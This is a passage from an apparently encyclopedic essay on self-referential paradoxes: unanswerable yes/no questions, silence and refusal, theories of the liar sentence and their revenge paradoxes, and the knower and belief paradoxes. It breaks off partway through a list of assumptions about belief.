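"Nope" works against the first question because Anna denies that she will use a certain word, and she doesn't use it. It fails against the second because she denies that she will give a negative reply, and that denial is itself a negative reply. A foreign word for "no" or a shake of the head also works against the first question and fails against the second. Olcott reports that somebody found this gap in the Carol question, and closed it by inserting "[yes/no]" to forbid other words. Asking about any negative reply is a better repair because synonyms then fail without being forbidden.

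People sometimes try to give two replies at once. In *question you can't answer* (2002), a thread on a mathematics forum, someone answered the question "is no your answer to this question?" with "no, yes is my answer to that question." If "yes" is the official answer, it is false, because it means that the answer is "no". The rest of the reply is true, which makes the whole sound like a solution, but it only corrects the official answer, as a bystander would.

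"I cannot answer that truthfully" is more candid. It is true if "answer" means "say yes or no". If "answer" covered every true response, the remark would refute itself, because it would be a true response to the question. Even on the narrow reading, the remark is sure to stay true only if Anna gets a single turn. Suppose she is asked, "Will you answer no, or say that you cannot answer truthfully?" As her only reply, either "yes" or "no" would be false, so she truthfully says that she cannot answer. But that is one of the two things the question mentions, so "yes" is now the correct answer. If she adds "yes", she has answered truthfully after all, and her first remark turns out to be false.

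Allowing a third answer does not eliminate paradoxical yes/no questions. Bentzen (2007), in *Is the Answer to this Question No*, considers a rule under which every yes/no question has exactly one of the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". The question "Is the answer to this question no?" could then have the answer "maybe" without contradiction. Bentzen then asks, "Is the answer to this question no or maybe?" If the answer is "yes", then it is "no" or "maybe", and so it is not "yes". If it is "no" or "maybe", it is one of the two answers the question mentions, and so it is "yes". The same method works for any finite list of answers, by asking whether the answer is one of those other than "yes".

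### Staying silent

Bentzen's argument assumes that every question gets exactly one answer, but a person can also stay silent. To test whether there is a question that someone with this option still cannot answer truthfully, suppose we ask Anna, "Will you answer no or stay silent?", and count her as silent if she hasn't answered within one minute.

If she says "yes", she has neither answered no nor stayed silent, so her reply is false. If she says "no", she has done one of the two things she denied, so that reply is also false. If she says nothing, the correct answer at the end of the minute is "yes". She hasn't given that answer, but she hasn't said anything false either.

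The function *f* maps what Anna does to the reply that is then correct. For this question, *f*(yes) = no, *f*(no) = yes and *f*(silence) = yes. The original no-question differs only in that *f*(silence) = no. Neither function has a fixed point, so Anna can't give the correct answer to either question. Mentioning silence in the question only changes which reply is correct when she stays silent. An answerer needs a fixed point to be both truthful and complete, but she can be truthful without one as long as she asserts nothing false.

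Olcott (2023), who started the online discussion *Self Referential Undecidability Construed as Incorrect Questions*, maintained that giving no answer is not a correct answer from Carol. Another participant replied that an omission cannot be an incorrect answer. Both are right, because silence is neither a correct nor an incorrect answer.

A more general question is "Will you do anything other than answer yes?" If Anna answers "yes", the correct answer is "no", and if she does anything else, the correct answer is "yes". She therefore cannot answer correctly, however many words or gestures we allow her, and no truthful answerer with this question in its range can be complete. Anna can still be truthful as long as she is free to do something that asserts nothing false. She can lose that freedom if silence acquires a meaning. For example, if a chairman announces that he will record silence as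 a "no" and everyone agrees, then staying silent means answering "no", which can be false.

Anna may know the correct answer during the minute. If she is certain that she will stay truthful, she can work out that she will be silent, and so that the correct answer to "Will you answer no or stay silent?" is "yes". She can't say it truthfully within the minute, but she can afterwards, because she is then in the same position as any bystander.

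### What a refusal reveals

An answerer can avoid saying anything false and still reveal information. In the puzzle with Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus, the questioner learned as much from an exploded head as from a "yes" or a "no". If B is equally likely to be any of the three gods, the tempered liar question yields about 1.585 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of three), while an ordinary yes/no question yields at most one.

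The same method can extract a secret. Suppose Anna has promised not to reveal whether her sister is in Paris, and someone asks, "Is it true both that you will answer no to this question and that your sister is in Paris?" If her sister is elsewhere, Anna can truthfully say "no". If her sister is in Paris, the question amounts to "Will you answer no to this question?", and Anna has to stay silent because neither "yes" nor "no" would be true. A questioner who knows that she answers whenever she truthfully can will infer from her silence that her sister is in Paris. To keep the secret, Anna must refuse the question in both cases, even though she could truthfully answer it in one. Keeping the secret therefore makes her answers less complete than truthfulness alone would.

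The questioner's inference also depends on Anna having heard the question, understood it and known where her sister is. An exploding head is hard to misread, but people stay silent for many reasons, and each additional reason makes silence less informative. With Uzquiano's silent god, for example, a "yes" or "no" to Wheeler and Barahona's first question leaves three of the six arrangements open, while silence leaves four. Wheeler and Barahona also invented a god called Devious, who lies when he is certain that he can and otherwise behaves like the random god. If a question leaves him no certain lie, he may therefore say "ja", say "da" or stay silent, and the questioner cannot tell from his response that he had no certain lie.

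## Theories of the liar sentence and the answers they allow

Silence keeps Anna from saying anything false, but it does not explain what is wrong with the liar sentence. A philosopher asked "Is the liar sentence true?" can take as long as he likes, and his reply does not change the facts, yet both "yes" and "no" seem to lead to a contradiction. To defend any reply, he must reject some step in the argument for that contradiction.

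### The argument, premise by premise

Let L be the liar sentence, so that L is the sentence "L is not true". The argument has three premises.

1. **Existence.** There is such a sentence as L.
2. **The truth principle.** For every sentence S, "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
3. **Classical logic.** Three of its rules matter here. Either a claim or its denial holds (*excluded middle*). If a conclusion follows from each of two alternatives, and one of them holds, then so does the conclusion (*reasoning by cases*). Anything at all follows from a contradiction (*explosion*).

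L is either true or not true, by excluded middle. If L is true, then L is not true, by the truth principle. If L is not true, then what L states is the case, so L is true by the same principle. Either way, L is both true and not true, which is a contradiction.

Explosion makes this far worse. Since L is true, either L is true or the moon is made of cheese. But L is also not true, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps prove any other claim.

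The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the truth principle into two rules. "Capture" leads from S to the claim that "S" is true, and "release" leads from that claim back to S. The first half of the liar argument uses release and the second uses capture, so a theory might restrict only one of them.

Giving up excluded middle does not by itself block the paradox. If we suppose that L is true, we get a contradiction, so we may conclude that L is not true. This conclusion is L itself, so by capture L is true. The argument relies on the rule that we may deny any supposition that leads to a contradiction, not on excluded middle, so anyone who gives up excluded middle must restrict this rule too.

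### Self-reference without "this sentence"

Banning the phrase "this sentence" would not let us reject the first premise, because there are many other ways to refer to a sentence. Kripke gives the name "Jack" to the words "Jack is short". The words exist before he names them, and we can name a string of words as we please. We could give the name "Jack" to "Jack is not true" in the same way. A description can also make a sentence refer to itself by accident. Someone might write "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realising that he is in room 101.

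The American philosopher W. V. Quine constructed a liar sentence that contains no name or description of the whole sentence:

"Yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation.

If we append the phrase "contains three words" to its own quotation, we get the true sentence "'Contains three words' contains three words." Quine does the same with a phrase that describes this operation. His sentence states that appending the quoted phrase to its own quotation yields a falsehood. That operation yields Quine's sentence itself, so the sentence is true if and only if it is false. Replacing "yields a falsehood" with "does not yield a truth" in both places gives an equivalent of L.

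Logicians can do the same in arithmetic. They first assign every formula a code number, which serves as its quotation. The *diagonal lemma* then says that, in any theory that includes basic arithmetic, for every formula *F*(*x*) with a gap *x* for a number, there is a sentence *D* for which the theory proves

*D* ↔ *F*(⌜*D*⌝).

Here ↔ means "if and only if", and ⌜*D*⌝ is the code number of *D*. If *F* expresses a property of sentences, *D* is provably equivalent to the claim that *D* has that property. The proof has four steps.

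1. Take any formula with a gap and fill the gap with the formula's own code number. This corresponds to appending a phrase to its own quotation.
2. Let *d*(*n*) be the code number of the sentence we get by doing this to the formula with code number *n*. Computing *d*(*n*) is purely mechanical, so the theory can express the function *d*.
3. Given *F*(*x*), form the new formula *F*(*d*(*x*)) and let *k* be its code number. Fill its gap with *k*, and let *D* be the resulting sentence, *F*(*d*(*k*)).
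4. We obtained *D* by filling the gap in formula number *k* with *k*, so *d*(*k*) is the code number of *D*. The theory can check this calculation. It can therefore replace *d*(*k*) with ⌜*D*⌝, which proves that *D* ↔ *F*(⌜*D*⌝).

Strictly speaking, *D* is a statement about numbers, but in proofs it behaves just like a statement about itself. Kripke concludes that self-referential sentences are "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

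### Tarski's theorem

Suppose a consistent theory with basic arithmetic also has a formula True(*x*) for which it proves the truth principle, S ↔ True(⌜S⌝), for every sentence S of its language. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(*x*)" gives a sentence λ (lambda) for which the theory proves

λ ↔ not True(⌜λ⌝).

The truth principle for the same sentence is

λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝).

Together these imply that True(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if it does not, so the theory is inconsistent after all. This is Tarski's theorem.

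Therefore, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Such a formula would make the truth principle hold for every sentence of arithmetic, but the principle would fail for λ. Arithmetic can, however, define which sentences a given theory proves.

The theorem applies to languages with classical logic, in which every formula with a gap is either true or false of each number. It also requires the word for truth in a language to belong to that same language. The theories below change one of these conditions or reinterpret the truth principle.

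### Five answers to one question

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on self-reference and paradox reports that there is no general agreement on how to solve the paradoxes. The table lists the reply a reasoner should give under each of five well-known theories.

| Theory | What it rejects or restricts | Reply to "Is the liar sentence true?" |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski's levels of language | Existence | "True in which language? No sentence denies its own truth in its own language." |
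| Burge's shifts of context | The truth principle when the context changes | "Not in the sense that the sentence uses, but yes in a wider sense." |
| Kripke's truth-value gaps | Excluded middle | "I accept neither 'yes' nor 'no'." |
| Gupta and Belnap's revision theory | The truth principle as a statement of fact | "Its value never settles." |
| Priest's true contradictions | Explosion | "Yes, and it is also not true." |

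### Levels and contexts

Tarski begins with a language that has no word for truth. A second language contains the first and adds a word, "true₁", for the true sentences of the first. A third adds "true₂" for the true sentences of the second, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes his conclusion that a definition of truth for a language needs an essentially stronger language.

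The diagonal lemma still produces a sentence in the second language that is equivalent to "This sentence is not true₁". But "true₁" applies only to sentences of the first language, so the sentence is not true₁, just as it states. We can therefore call it true₂ in the third language. There is no contradiction, because "true₁" and "true₂" are different words.

Tarski's hierarchy works well for formal languages, his main concern, but it fits English badly. English has a single word "true", and we can say "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" using the word in the same sense both times. Kripke adds that someone who calls all of Nixon's statements about Watergate false would have to choose a level above all of them, often without knowing what Nixon said. If Nixon and Dean each say this about the other's statements, each claim would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible,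 although both claims can have clear truth values.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge keeps the levels but lets the context determine which one a speaker means. In *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Leonard describes Burge's view that "true" is an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference depends on the context. Suppose the liar sentence states that it is not true*ᵢ*, meaning true at level *i*. The usual argument shows that it cannot be true*ᵢ*. Since this is what the sentence states, we naturally call it true, but reflecting on it has changed the context, so we now mean true at some higher level *k*. The two conclusions are consistent, just as "It is raining here", said in Oslo, is consistent with "It is not raining here", said in Rome.

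On this theory, we can infer from S that "S" is true only if we keep track of the context. Burge thinks speakers need not choose a level in advance, because listeners interpret "true" at whatever level makes sense of the conversation. This answers part of Kripke's objection about Nixon and Dean. The main problem is that English shows no obvious sign of this hidden variable. Even if the variable would remove a paradox, that does not show that the word "true" contains it. The philosopher Haim Gaifman has also questioned whether Burge's account of how listeners choose the level contributes anything to the theory.

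### A gap between true and false

Kripke keeps one word for truth and lets it apply to sentences that contain it. The step-by-step construction described earlier never gives the liar sentence a value, so a reasoner who accepts his theory should not answer "yes" or "no". Tarski's theorem does not apply, because "true" is neither true nor false of some sentences. In the finished language, any sentence S and the claim that "S" is true are both true, both false, or both without a value.

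The table lists Kripke as rejecting excluded middle, but he denied that he was changing logic. He regarded a sentence as an attempt to make a statement, and thought the liar sentence was meaningful but failed to make one. He compared his rules for such sentences to conventions for arithmetic terms that stand for no number. We would not call those conventions a new arithmetic. This explains why he could use ordinary mathematics to describe the gaps, but a reasoner using the language still cannot assert "Either L is true or L is not true."

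The theory also has a less obvious problem with the word "if". In its simplest version, "If P, then Q" means "Either P is false or Q is true", evaluated by Kleene's rules. When P and Q both lack a value, so does the conditional. Even "If L is true, then L is true" therefore has no value. The truth principle for L also has no value, although the theory is designed to always give L and "L is true" the same status. The American philosopher Hartry Field has added a stronger "if" to repair this, but his theory is much more complicated.

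### Values that never settle

The revision theory, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed in detail, keeps classical logic and treats the truth principle as a definition of truth. The definition is circular, because it explains when "L is true" holds in terms of L, which mentions truth. The theory therefore uses the principle as a rule for improving a guess about which sentences are true.

Suppose we first guess that no sentence is true. "Snow is white" still holds under this guess, because snow is white, and so does "L is not true". Our second guess is therefore that both sentences are true. But "L is not true" fails under the second guess, so our third guess is that L is not true, and our fourth is that it is true again. "Snow is white" stays true from the second guess onwards, but L keeps changing.

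The contradiction disappears because "If L is true, then it is not true" now describes successive guesses. If L is true under one guess, it is not true under the next. The reasoner can report that L never settles, but has no lasting answer to whether it is true. The truth principle fails for L within each guess.

Gupta and Belnap conclude that truth is a circular concept. In their view, it provides a rule for revising guesses about which sentences are true instead of a fixed collection of true sentences. This is the main drawback of their view, since we ordinarily expect a sentence either to belong to such a collection or not. Revision can also fail to find solutions that exist, as repeated correction did with the three speakers A, B and C.

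### A true contradiction

Priest accepts the argument as far as the conclusion that L is both true and not true. He rejects only explosion, so he need not accept that the moon is made of cheese. His view that some contradictions are true is called *dialetheism*. Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues report in *Notes to Liar Paradox* that Priest and Richard Routley coined the term. They credit F. G. Asenjo with first proposing, in 1966, the logic that Priest later popularized and named LP, for "Logic of Paradox".

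In LP a sentence can be true, false or both, which blocks the last step of the argument about the moon. "L is true or the moon is made of cheese" is true because its first half is true, and "L is not true" is also true. But "the moon is made of cheese" is only false, so the step would lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion. Priest must therefore give up the general rule that "P or Q" and "not P" together imply Q.

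People use this rule constantly. If Anna knows her keys are either in her coat or on the table, and she finds they are not in her coat, she concludes that they are on the table. A dialetheist can still use the rule when he has reason to think the subject contains no contradictions, but he can't justify it by logic alone.

Another drawback of Priest's view is that a denial doesn't rule out the truth of what it denies. In conversation, we usually take "The door is not locked" to rule out that the door is locked. Priest would also reject the earlier claim that every sound reasoner is consistent. A reasoner who asserts both that L is true and that L is not true is inconsistent, but on his view both assertions are true.

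### Revenge

Each theory describes what is unusual about the liar sentence, and critics use that description to construct a new paradox, called a *revenge paradox*. For example, according to the gap theory, the liar sentence has no truth value, so critics construct the sentence "This sentence is false or has no truth value."

- If R is true, then it is false or has no truth value, so it is not true.
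- If R is false, its first half is correct, so R is true.
- If R has no truth value, its second half is correct, so R is true.

Saying that R falls into a gap therefore doesn't help, because that would make R true. Kripke's language avoids this paradox only because it can't express R with its intended meaning. The best translation of "L has no truth value" is "L is not true, and the denial of L is not true." In Kripke's language we can always replace "S is true" with S, so the first half is equivalent to the denial of L, and the second half to L. By the same rule, we can rewrite these as "The denial of L is true" and "L is true". Saying that L is neither true nor false is therefore equivalent to saying that it is both, so a gap theorist who asserted the first would also have to assert the second.

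Kripke admits that his language cannot express that the liar sentence is not true. Only a richer language can, and he writes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us". He replies that words such as "paradoxical" and "grounded" are philosophers' terms, and he offers his theory as a model of how people use "true" before they reflect on it. He also doubts that any language could express everything.

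Kripke also suggests "closing off" the word "true" after the construction is finished, by making it false of every sentence that the construction has not made true. The reasoner can then say "The liar sentence is not true." But this statement is the liar sentence, so the reasoner has asserted a sentence and also declared it not true. The truth principle now holds only for sentences that had a truth value before the change. Kripke concedes that the closed-off word no longer expresses truth for the language it belongs to, so a richer language is still needed.

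A gap theorist can avoid this by distinguishing rejection from denial. He refuses to accept that L is true and also refuses to accept that it is not true, much as Anna can refuse to say either "yes" or "no". This reply seems to fit the gap theory best, because it needs no new word for truth. However, it lets him show his attitude to L without letting him state what is special about L. Field tries to state this by saying that L is not *determinately* true. A critic can then construct "This sentence is not determinately true", and Field answers with a stronger notion of determinacy. His theory contains infinitely many such notions, each stronger than the last, and none covers every case.

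The other theories face revenge too. Critics of the revision theory can propose "This sentence is not stably true", where "stably true" means that the sentence eventually counts as true and stays so, whatever guess we start with. Suppose we could add this phrase to the language with exactly that meaning. If the sentence is stably true, what it states is wrong, so it fails at every stage and is not stably true. If it is not stably true, what it states is correct, so it holds at every stage and is stably true. A revision theorist can reply that the phrase belongs to a richer language for describing revision, and that explaining how "true" works does not require a language that can describe all of its own workings. This reply brings back a distinction much like Tarski's, but between truth and the theory of truth.

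Critics of Priest use the sentence "This sentence is only false." If it is only false, then what it states is correct, so it is also true. If it is true, it is only false, so it is not true. Priest can accept this as another true contradiction. But then even "only false" does not exclude truth, and critics ask how he can say that an ordinary sentence is false and not also true. His best reply, like the gap theorist's, is to rule out a claim by refusing to accept it instead of asserting its denial.

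Priest faces a different problem from *Curry sentences*, which don't need the words "not" or "false". Let C be "If C is true, then 1 = 0." Suppose C is true. Then if C is true, 1 = 0, and since we supposed that C is true, 1 = 0. This proves that if C is true, then 1 = 0, which is C itself. So C is true, and therefore 1 = 0. The argument never uses explosion, so rejecting explosion does not stop it. A dialetheist must also weaken the rules for "if", for example by restricting arguments that use the same supposition twice, as this one does. Critics object that the liar and Curry paradoxes are so similar that they should not need separate treatments.

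A critic of Tarski can propose the sentence "This sentence is not true at any level." Tarski's defender replies that none of the languages has a word that covers every level, because any language that could describe them all would have a higher level above it. This reply is consistent, but in giving it the defender seems to talk about all the levels in English.

Applied to Burge's theory, Leonard's *Super-Liar* is a sentence that states that it is not true in any context. A contextualist can reply that what "any context" covers also depends on the context, just as "everyone" in "Everyone is here" normally means a limited group. After thinking about the Super-Liar, we can call it true in a context that its "any" did not cover. Burge explains the original liar sentence in the same way, so contextualists regard revenge as the phenomenon they set out to explain. But to state their theory, they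 seem to need to talk about every context without exception. The philosopher Michael Glanzberg accepts that nobody can speak about absolutely everything at once, while Lorenzo Rossi argues that contextualists about truth need not accept this.

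## Sentences a reasoner cannot know or believe

If we replace "true" in the liar sentence with "known" or "believed", the result depends on whose knowledge or belief we mean. Some of the resulting sentences produce contradictions as bad as the liar's. Others are true and lead to no contradiction, and anyone can accept them except the person they are about.

### An exam the pupil cannot know about

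A teacher tells a pupil, "There will be an exam tomorrow and you do not know it." Suppose the pupil knows that this announcement is true. Then she knows that there will be an exam tomorrow. But anything she knows is true, so the second half of the announcement is true, and she does not know that there will be an exam tomorrow. This is a contradiction, so the pupil cannot know that the announcement is true.

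The announcement is still true if the teacher gives the exam and the pupil was unsure whether to believe her. A colleague who has seen the exam papers and can tell that the pupil is in doubt may know that the announcement is true, and he can pass this knowledge on to anyone except the pupil.

The puzzle usually covers a longer period. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the teacher promises a surprise test, meaning one whose day the pupils cannot know beforehand. A pupil objects that the test can't be on Friday, because by Thursday she would know the day. With Friday ruled out, it can't be on Wednesday either, because she would know by Tuesday. The same reasoning rules out Monday, so she concludes that a surprise test is impossible. Yet teachers can announce a surprise test and still give one.

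If there has been no test by Thursday evening, only the one-day announcement remains. W. V. Quine held in 1953 that the pupil's argument proves only that she does not know the announcement is true, so a test on any day would surprise her. This is correct for the one-day announcement but seems too strong for the whole week, because on Sunday the pupil does seem to know that a surprise test is coming.

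### From the exam to the knower paradox

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague interpreted the teacher's announcement as partly about itself. The version with one possible exam day becomes "Either there will be an exam tomorrow and you do not know it, or you know that this announcement is false." Longer versions add more possible exam days. Kaplan and Montague noticed that we can also remove all the days, which leaves "You know that this sentence is false."

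The knower paradox arises from the sentence "You know that this sentence is false." If the sentence is true, then you know that it is false. Whatever you know is true, so the sentence would also be false, which is a contradiction. The sentence must therefore be false. But you have just proved this, so you know that the sentence is false, which is what it states, and so it is also true. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, reconstruct the original derivation and report that there is still little agreement about how to solve the paradox.

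Probably no real teacher means to include the extra clause about knowing the announcement to be false. But the argument no longer involves an exam, so it doesn't depend on the classroom setting. Later authors usually move the "not" and discuss the sentence "No one knows this very sentence." The encyclopedia entry attributes this change to carelessness but describes the new version as cleaner.

### The proof, line by line

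Let D be the sentence "Anna does not know D." The diagonal lemma provides such a sentence in arithmetic. In English, we could hand Anna a card that reads "Anna does not know the sentence on this card."

The proof uses two principles about knowledge. *Factivity* is the principle that whatever Anna knows is true. *Knowledge by proof* is the principle that Anna knows whatever she has proved from principles she knows.

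| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna knows D. | Supposition |
| 2 | D is true. | Line 1 and **factivity** |
| 3 | Anna does not know D. | Line 2 and what D states |
| 4 | Anna does not know D. | Line 1 leads to a contradiction, so we deny it |
| 5 | D is true. | Line 4 and what D states |
| 6 | Anna knows D. | Lines 1 to 5 and **knowledge by proof** |
| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 4 and 6 |

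Lines 3 and 4 make the same claim, but only line 3 depends on the supposition. Line 5 therefore depends only on factivity and the meaning of D. If Anna knows both and follows the proof, she seems to know D.

Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, separates two assumptions that together justify line 6. Let K(⌜S⌝) mean that Anna knows the sentence S. The first assumption is

K(⌜K(⌜D⌝) → D⌝),

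which says that Anna knows that if she knows D, then D. The second is *closure*. If Anna knows one claim, and a second claim follows from it by logic and arithmetic alone, then she knows the second claim too. Arithmetic proves that D is equivalent to "Anna does not know D", so factivity for D is the only premise she needs.

The pupil in the one-day exam is better off than Anna, who can prove all of D. The pupil can prove that she does not know the announcement, but she can't prove that there will be an exam, so the proof gives her no reason to think the announcement is true.

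A bystander can follow lines 1 to 5 and conclude that D is true and that Anna does not know it. The difficulty is explaining why Anna, who has followed the same lines, should know less. If D were instead "Nobody knows D", the bystander would have the same problem as Anna.

Scepticism about knowledge does little to resolve the paradox. A sceptic who holds that nobody knows anything must agree that Anna does not know D, which makes D true. To avoid the contradiction, he must deny that proving D is enough for knowing it. The encyclopedia entry calls this an embarrassing position for a sceptic, whose usual complaint is that other people believe things without proof.

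### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Montague showed that the same problem affects necessity and many other notions. A common way to state his theorem begins with a theory T that includes basic arithmetic and has a formula N(*x*) with a gap for the code number of a sentence. Suppose that

1. T proves N(⌜S⌝) → S, for every sentence S, and
2. whenever T proves a sentence S, it also proves N(⌜S⌝).

Then T is inconsistent. To prove this, we apply the diagonal lemma to "not N(*x*)", which gives a sentence D such that T proves

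D ↔ not N(⌜D⌝).

By the first condition, T proves that N(⌜D⌝) implies D, and therefore that N(⌜D⌝) implies its own denial. So T proves "not N(⌜D⌝)", and hence D. By the second condition, it then proves N(⌜D⌝), which contradicts "not N(⌜D⌝)".

*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes the results of 1960 and 1963 as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. A formula that satisfies the truth principle meets both of Montague's conditions, so Tarski's theorem follows from Montague's. The conditions are weaker than the truth principle because they require N(⌜S⌝) to hold only when T proves S, not whenever S is true. They therefore apply to knowledge, since a reasoner can know everything she has proved while not knowing many other truths. They also apply to a theory's own proofs, which is the subject of Löb's theorem.

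### Does Anna know what she has proved?

Hardly anyone rejects factivity, because a false belief is not knowledge, however well supported. The other steps are all disputed. De Vos and colleagues judge proposed solutions by criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack. One criterion is that a solution that rejects a principle must give a reason besides the fact that the principle leads to a paradox.

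Jerzak reports that Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 for giving up closure. Some closure principles are open to doubt apart from the paradox. An author may have good grounds for every statement in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, because many small risks of error add up. So she might know each statement without knowing that all of them are true. But the knower paradox requires only one premise, so there are no separate risks to add up.

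People can also lack knowledge of something they have proved. The encyclopedia entry describes a student who correctly guesses that a step in his proof is valid, and so proves a theorem without knowing that the theorem is true. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer came to doubt the proof of his most famous theorem. In both cases the prover lacks full understanding of the proof or full confidence in it. But Anna's proof takes five short lines, and we may suppose that she understands and accepts each one.

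Cross (2001), in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure*, replied to the argument against closure with a version of the paradox that does not assume closure. He replaced "Anna knows S" with "S follows from something Anna knows". Let D′ be the sentence "D′ does not follow from anything Anna knows." If D′ follows from something Anna knows, then it is true, because whatever follows from a truth is true. But then it does not follow from anything she knows. So the supposition was wrong, and D′ is true.

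This proof relies on the principle that if a sentence follows from something Anna knows, then it is true. If Anna knows this principle, then D′ follows from something she knows, which contradicts D′. We never claim that Anna knows D′ itself, so denying closure does not block the argument.

An opponent of closure can still ask how Anna came to know the principle. If she deduced it from factivity, we need closure to say that her deduction gave her knowledge. In a 2004 reply to Cross, Gabriel Uzquiano suggested that closure might be at fault after all.

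Cross defends closure and gives reasons to doubt that Anna knows factivity for D. This doubt is less strange in arithmetic than in English. If D has code number 587, Anna must know a statement of the form "If Anna knows sentence number 587, then …", with D itself in place of the dots. To know this, she needs to know which sentence has that number, as well as what knowledge is. Jerzak compares this to the statement "If I know the first sentence John uttered yesterday, then Mary came to the party last night." If John's first sentence was that Mary came to the party last night, the statement is true, but someone who has no idea what John said does not know it.

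Anna can overcome this difficulty by working out the code. The difficulty does not arise if the card is in front of her, since she can see which sentence it contains and understands every word. Denying that she knows factivity for this one sentence then looks like a device for avoiding the paradox, which Haack warns against in her criterion.

### Levels of knowledge

Another response is to treat "know" as Tarski treated "true". In 1983 C. Anthony Anderson proposed a hierarchy of knowledge predicates, written here as "knows₁", "knows₂" and so on. Let D₁ be "Anna does not know₁ D₁." Lines 1 to 5 then prove that Anna does not know₁ D₁, so D₁ is true. Anna knows₂ D₁ because she has proved it, and this is consistent with her not knowing₁ it.

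This fits the natural thought that Anna learns D by reflecting on her failure to know it. The drawback, as with Tarski's levels, is that people use the word "know" without choosing a level. On a strict hierarchy, Anna also cannot say that everything she knows at any level is true, because no single word "know" covers all the levels. The sentence "Anna does not know this sentence at any level" would bring the paradox back if she could express it.

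Poggiolesi, in *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, argues that Anderson's solution depends on an incorrect argument. Dean and Kurokawa (2014), in *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, accept that the paradox gives some reason to distinguish levels of knowledge, but not to recognise a uniform hierarchy like Anderson's. They also argue that the knowledge in the paradox is closer to mathematical provability than to a notion unconnected to evidence or justification. If they are right, rejecting line 6 is harder than it first appears, because having a proof is part of this sort of knowledge.

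### Changing the grammar

Montague's own conclusion concerned the grammar of "Anna knows", which the proofs above treat as a *predicate*, an expression that attaches to the name of a sentence, such as a code number. We can instead treat "Anna knows that" as an *operator*, which attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. Attaching it to "It is raining" gives "Anna knows that it is raining", which does not mention any sentence. The diagonal lemma produces sentences about code numbers, so it no longer gives us D.

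Formal logics of knowledge standardly treat "knows" as an operator that attaches to a sentence. This avoids the paradox, but it leaves much ordinary talk about knowledge impossible to express. Jerzak's examples are "John didn't know the first thing he said yesterday" and "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too." The first contains only a description of a sentence, so the operator has no sentence to attach to. The second covers everything Sally might know, so no finite list of sentences can replace it.

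Anna loses the ability to make general statements about herself in the same way. She can say that if she knows it is raining, then it is raining, and likewise for snow. But she can't say "Everything I know is true", "I have forgotten something I knew yesterday" or "There are truths I do not know". An answerer needs statements like these to talk about her own reliability.

We could restore them by allowing statements about all propositions. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, shows that this can also restore the paradox. He adds variables for propositions to basic arithmetic and gives every formula a code that is another sentence instead of a number, so that an operator can attach to it. He then adds axioms that describe the diagonal construction for these codes and proves a version of the diagonal lemma for operators. The knower paradox follows as before. Grim also proves that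 the enlarged arithmetic is consistent if basic arithmetic is, so the additions alone do not produce the contradiction.

Other logicians had already shown that a predicate can avoid the paradox if the language limits what we can say with it. Grim concludes that whether the paradox arises depends on how much a system can express rather than on whether it uses a predicate or an operator. Choosing an operator therefore avoids the paradox only if the language is too weak for Anna to describe her own knowledge in general terms.

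### Changing the logic

Jerzak keeps the predicate, factivity, Anna's knowledge of factivity and a version of closure, but rejects the step from line 3 to line 4. His theory extends Kripke's theory of truth and Field's stronger "if" to knowledge, so a sentence can have the value 1, ½ or 0. If a sentence has value *x*, its denial still has value 1 − *x*.

The value of "Anna knows S" is the lowest value S has in any situation that is possible as far as Anna knows, including the actual one. Suppose D has value ½ in all of these situations. Then "Anna knows D" has value ½, and "Anna does not know D" has value 1 − ½ = ½, the same as D. The equation *x* = 1 − *x* had no solution when the only values were 0 and 1, but ½ solves it.

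If "Anna knows D" leads to a contradiction, we can conclude that its value is not 1. But its value might be ½, and then line 4 also has value ½, so the proof has not established line 4. Jerzak constructs a model in which all his principles about knowledge hold and no contradiction holds. The model shows that no proof from these principles, not just this one, can derive a contradiction.

Purely arithmetical sentences always have value 1 or 0 in this theory, so ordinary mathematics keeps its classical logic. But when a supposition involves truth or knowledge, Anna must stop denying it merely because it leads to a contradiction. She also needs Field's "if", which Jerzak admits is nearly impossible to explain informally. And she cannot report that she does not know D, since it is indeterminate whether she does.

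Jerzak thinks these drawbacks are acceptable in natural language, where it is hard to deny that a person who can read the card knows what it says. He leaves the question open for mathematics, partly because the reasoners in his models know every mathematical truth. His best argument is that the liar paradox already gives us reason to doubt classical logic. A philosopher who accepts truth-value gaps in response to the liar can treat the knower the same way. Someone who has kept classical logic despite the liar has less reason to give it up for the knower, and must choose among the other responses.

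### You do not believe this sentence

A belief can be false, so line 2 of the knower proof does not follow if we replace "knows" with "believes". The encyclopedia entry credits John Buridan with the example "You do not believe this sentence." Let B be "Anna does not believe B." If Anna believes B, it is false, and if she does not believe it, it is true. Neither case is contradictory, and a bystander who knows whether Anna believes B can work out whether it is true.

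Anna is in much the same position as with the no-question. If she believes B, her belief is false. If she denies B without also believing it, her denial is false. If she has no opinion, she makes no error but misses a truth. Having no opinion corresponds to staying silent, but she may not be able to keep it up once she notices that she has no opinion.

Tyler Burge discussed Buridan's example in 1978, and Michael Caie discussed sentences of this kind in 2012. To get a contradiction, we need assumptions about Anna's access to her own beliefs as well as about her logic. The following five assumptions are enough.

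1. Anna believes that B is true if and only if she does not believe B.
2. She never believes both a claim and its denial.
3. She believes whatever plainly follows from her beliefs.
4. If she believes a claim, she believes that she believes it.
5. If she does not believe a claim, she believes that she does not believe it.

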